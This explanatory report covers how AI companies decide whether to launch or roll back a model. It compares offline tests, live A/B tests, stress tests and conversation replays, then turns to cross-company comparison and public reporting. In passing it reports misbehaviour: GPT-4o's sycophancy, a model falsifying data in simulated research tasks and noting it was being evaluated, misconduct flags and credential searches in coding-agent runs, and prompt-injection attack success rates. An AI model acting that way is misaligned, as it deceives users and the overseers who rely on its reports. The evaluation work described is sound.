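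### Whether to launch

Many launch rules start with offline tests that a model has to pass. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it was using its challenge sets for launch decisions. The company can set the pass mark before it sees the results and reject a bad model before any user encounters it. But nobody knows which live rate a pass mark corresponds to, and the challenge sets predicted the direction of live changes in only 16 of 27 cases.

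Companies also make exceptions to their limits. On one offline test, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and on sexual exploitation. OpenAI launched it anyway, noting that o4-mini had scored about as badly on threatening hate and that its researchers judged the sexual exploitation violations to be of low severity. These may be good reasons, but when a company can waive a limit for reasons it finds afterward, the launch decision depends more on expert judgment than on the limit.

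Other teams rely mainly on user outcomes in A/B tests, as Microsoft did for Copilot and Meta did for its character chatbots. The argument is that a product exists for its users, who know whether it helped them. The standard counterexample is the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which users liked in A/B tests even though it was sycophantic. But an A/B test can measure more than approval, since the company can also grade responses from both groups for sycophancy.

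After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI gave more weight to expert judgment. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. In May 2025, it said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like ...". It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some launches, in which interested users would try a model early and give direct feedback.

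Giving experts a veto can block good models. If each of ten testers wrongly objects to 5% of good models, independently of the others, at least one will object to 40% of good models. A veto therefore works better as a pause than as a final decision. During the pause, the tester describes the suspected fault, the company collects prompts where it should appear, and someone grades the old and new models' answers without knowing which is which. About 200 prompts per version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 20%. A check of this size would have delayed the GPT-4o update only slightly.

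Williams and colleagues want forecasts to inform the decision too, and want them checked against live rates after every release. OpenAI has already used replay results in some deployment decisions, although it acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted increase is real. A company that checks its forecasts this way will know after ten launches how far off they tend to be, whereas it can use a pass mark for years without learning whether the mark was set at the right level.

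In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each combined several kinds of evidence. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass, and a period of restricted use, before employees could use it more widely as a coding agent. For the public release, OpenAI reported results from difficult tests, replays of employees' tasks and outside testers. It also added monitoring for misconduct when customers use the model with tools.

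Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports slightly more misaligned behavior overall than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. The model also gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic released the model, so a decline on one offline test evidently doesn't automatically block a launch there. Whether a result counts as a decline also depends on which older model it is compared with. Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions.

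For common, mild faults, decisions should depend mostly on how often the fault occurs in a small live A/B test, and the company should set the largest acceptable increase before the test starts. This can't work for severe faults, because the test would expose users to them and would probably be too small to detect them.

### Frequency and severity

The table compares two faults, with invented costs.

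| | Common, mild fault | Rare, severe fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 250 per 100,000 turns | 1 per 10 million turns |
| Cost of one case | 1 unit | 1,000,000 units |
| Expected cost per turn | 0.0025 | 0.1 |
| Expected cases in a million replayed turns | 2,500 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one case in the replay | almost 100% | about 10% |

The rare fault does 40 times as much expected harm, yet nine out of ten replays of this size would contain no case of it. By the rule of three, even if a million turns contain no case, the rate could still be 3 per million, which would put the expected harm at 3 units per turn, 1,200 times that of the mild fault. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that those behaviors still require difficult tests.

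A stress test, which puts the model in dangerous situations on purpose, needs far fewer prompts because it skips the ordinary ones. The expected cost per turn is

share of turns with the dangerous situation × failure rate in that situation × cost of a failure.

Suppose the situation arises in 1 of 100,000 turns. To show that the severe fault does no more total harm than the mild one, the company must show that the model fails in at most 0.025% of such situations. That takes about 12,000 stress-test prompts without a failure, or about 1.2 billion randomly sampled turns of live traffic without one. Live traffic is still useful for estimating how often the situation arises, because a classifier can detect it from users' messages alone.

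The figure of a million units is a guess, and people will disagree about it. But the severe fault does more harm overall as long as one severe case is at least 25,000 times as bad as a mild one. A death is surely that much worse than an unearned compliment. A harder problem is that the 12,000 prompts must resemble the dangerous situations real users get into, including those nobody has thought of.

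A failure in a stress test should be able to stop a launch, but a pass is weaker evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo didn't treat low rates like this as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had little time to test and the model often mentioned being evaluated (in 41% of samples at one setting).

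Serious and minor faults also need separate totals, because a combined rate can fall while serious faults increase. In OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks, the monitor flagged minor misconduct in 19.46% of Sol's runs and 13.62% of Astra's. Sol had 73 serious flags and Astra had about half as many. If Astra had instead had twice as many as Sol, the combined rate would still have fallen from about 19.6% to 13.9%.

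### When the test and live traffic disagree

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, an offline test shows a new model is 40% worse than the old one on some behavior, and an A/B test shows it is 22% better. If both changes are too large to be chance, the company can look for the cause by making the offline test more like live traffic one step at a time, running the old and new models at every step.

| Measurement | Old model | New model | Change |
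|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 10.0% | 14.0% | +40% |
| Same grader and unit as the live metric | 8.0% | 11.0% | +38% |
| Prompts reweighted to the live mix | 2.0% | 2.6% | +30% |
| Run through the whole product | 1.2% | 1.0% | −17% |
| Recent conversations replayed | 1.0% | 0.8% | −20% |
| Live A/B test | 0.9% | 0.7% | −22% |

1. **Check the grader and the unit.** This comes first because it is cheap and uses answers the company already has. The same grader should mark both sets of answers, per turn or per conversation but not a mixture, and people should check a sample from each. They should also look for features that the grader rewards by accident. On HealthBench, a test of health advice that can favor long answers, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6. After OpenAI adjusted for length, Sol was slightly ahead, with 57.0 to 56.5.
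2. **Reweight the prompts.** This also needs no new answers. If the new model is worse only on a kind of request that is rare in live traffic, the difference will shrink or reverse here.
3. **Rerun the test through the product.** The system prompt, memory, tools and filters should be the ones that users get, and the settings need checking. In tests for Anthropic's earlier system cards, the security firm Gray Swan had labeled some runs "without thinking" although the models were reasoning before they answered, because a default setting had changed.
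4. **Replay recent conversations.** This replaces the test's prompts with real ones and supplies real histories. If both models' replay rates match the live rates, the original prompts probably caused whatever difference was left. If replay agrees with the test instead, the cause may be the way the new model changes conversations, or a fault in the A/B test.
5. **Read transcripts.** By now the company knows which ones to read. In the example, the result reversed when the product was added, so the useful cases are those in which the new model failed alone and succeeded inside the product.

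In this example, the transcripts might show that the system prompt makes up for a weakness in the new model. The A/B test would then be accurate for the company's chatbot, and the offline test would be accurate for businesses that use the model through the API with their own instructions. The company could launch the new model in the chatbot and hold it back from the API.

Reading a few transcripts at the beginning is worthwhile too, since a broken grader is often obvious after ten of them.

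The company may have to decide before it has finished investigating why the offline and live results disagree. For a severe harm, it should act as if the worse result were true. For a mild one, it can use the live result if the A/B test was large enough to rule out an unacceptable increase in that harm.

### Whether to roll back

After a launch, the company has to know whether users are worse off with the new version than with the one it can restore. The best evidence is how often the fault occurs in live traffic on both versions at the same time, which requires keeping a small random group of users on the old version. If everyone has already switched, the company can replay the past few days' conversations through both versions. The offline tests that the new version passed before launch are no reason to keep it, since they did not reveal the fault. Average ratings can mislead for the same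 reason as before launch.

A rollback should need less evidence than a launch. Suppose a new version causes 50 additional bad answers per 100,000, and the product gives 100 million answers a day. Users would receive 50,000 additional bad answers each day the company spent refining the estimate. If the company rolls back by mistake, it can release the model again next week. For a severe fault, one confirmed case that the old version would have avoided may be enough to justify a rollback.

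Rolling back also has drawbacks, because users lose the new version's improvements and the old version may have its own faults. Changing the system prompt is quicker. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o before the full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company later wrote that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does. Developers should therefore keep tracking the live metric after such a fix to check whether it was enough.

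### How to compare companies

Nobody can fairly rank companies' models by the rates in their system cards, because each company has its own rules, prompts and graders. Even results from nearly identical tests can be hard to compare. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published results from Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1.

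The two versions of the benchmark had nearly the same number of attacks (1,810 and 1,804), but the models were tested with different safeguards. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Anthropic left out its special protection against prompt injection but kept its standard filters, which sent 23% of Fable's runs to an older Claude model. Anthropic also reports this benchmark only for models that human attackers hadn't targeted in the competitions that supplied the attacks, because targeted models tend to do worse. Fable may well be more resistant than Astra, but the two percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

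A fair comparison gives every model the same prompts at about the same time, through the same kind of access, and uses the same judges. For ordinary behavior such as sycophancy, the prompts should come from real conversations that no company selected because its own models failed on them. Sheahan and Carroll did much of this with public chats. Because companies disagree about which content to allow, Sheahan and Carroll let the judge decide what counted as misaligned instead of applying OpenAI's rules. This removes one company's policy but introduces the judge's standards. Using judges from several companies, and reporting the ranking under each, would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

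Someone choosing a chatbot needs a comparison of the products, including their memory and system prompts, while a developer who will write their own system prompt needs a comparison of the models through the API.

### Privacy and outside access

Live prevalence is the most useful measure for several of these decisions, but usually only the company can calculate it, because conversations contain medical histories, family quarrels and business secrets that companies can't simply publish. For its replay study, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and personal details and reported only totals.

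The study left out temporary chats, which also affects the result because people may use them for their most sensitive questions. If the excluded conversations made up 20% of traffic and had twice the failure rate of the rest, the true rate would be 1.2 times the measured one. A company could publish the share of traffic it excluded without revealing anything about individual users.

Outside testers have more influence on stress tests than on live measurements. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, including two with access to its visible reasoning, and OpenAI published the findings. Apollo ran its own scenarios and did not sample ChatGPT's traffic. Outsiders who want to estimate live rates mostly have to replay public conversations, and they can't check the results themselves.

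Sheahan and Carroll propose that companies test public collections of consented chats against their private data, so that outsiders know which rates the public chats can predict. They also call for newer collections with long conversations and tool use. An auditor could also send a grader to the company, which would run it on a random sample of conversations and return only the counts. The auditor would never receive the conversations, but would need to verify that the company drew the sample honestly and ran the grader unchanged. Some users would also have to accept an outside grader processing their chats.

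### What to tell the public

People who use a chatbot mainly want to know how often it fails them and how badly. A company can show how often by publishing a live failure rate with its unit, sample size and margin of error, and can help show how badly by reporting severe failures separately. A failure rate from a challenge set is misleading unless the company publishing it says that the prompts were chosen for difficulty. OpenAI includes this warning several times in its card for Astra.

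A percentage change alone also doesn't show how common a behavior is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary of the Astra launch, reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol" in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. This is accurate, but it omits the rates, which the counts in the full card put at about 13 per 10,000 tasks for Sol and 6 for Astra. The summary also leaves out the increase in credential searches and the differences between employees' and customers' use, although two more sentences could have covered all of this.

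Measuring hallucination requires at least two numbers, the rate of correct answers and the rate of incorrect ones. On factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more of both, so it is true both that it knows more and that it makes more false statements. Someone who checks every answer may prefer Mythos 5.1, but someone who can't check may be better off with Mythos 5.

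The company should publish its forecast at launch and the live rate some weeks later, in the same unit and with the same grader, even for small updates. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update of GPT-4o in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it has since promised to explain the known limitations of incremental updates.
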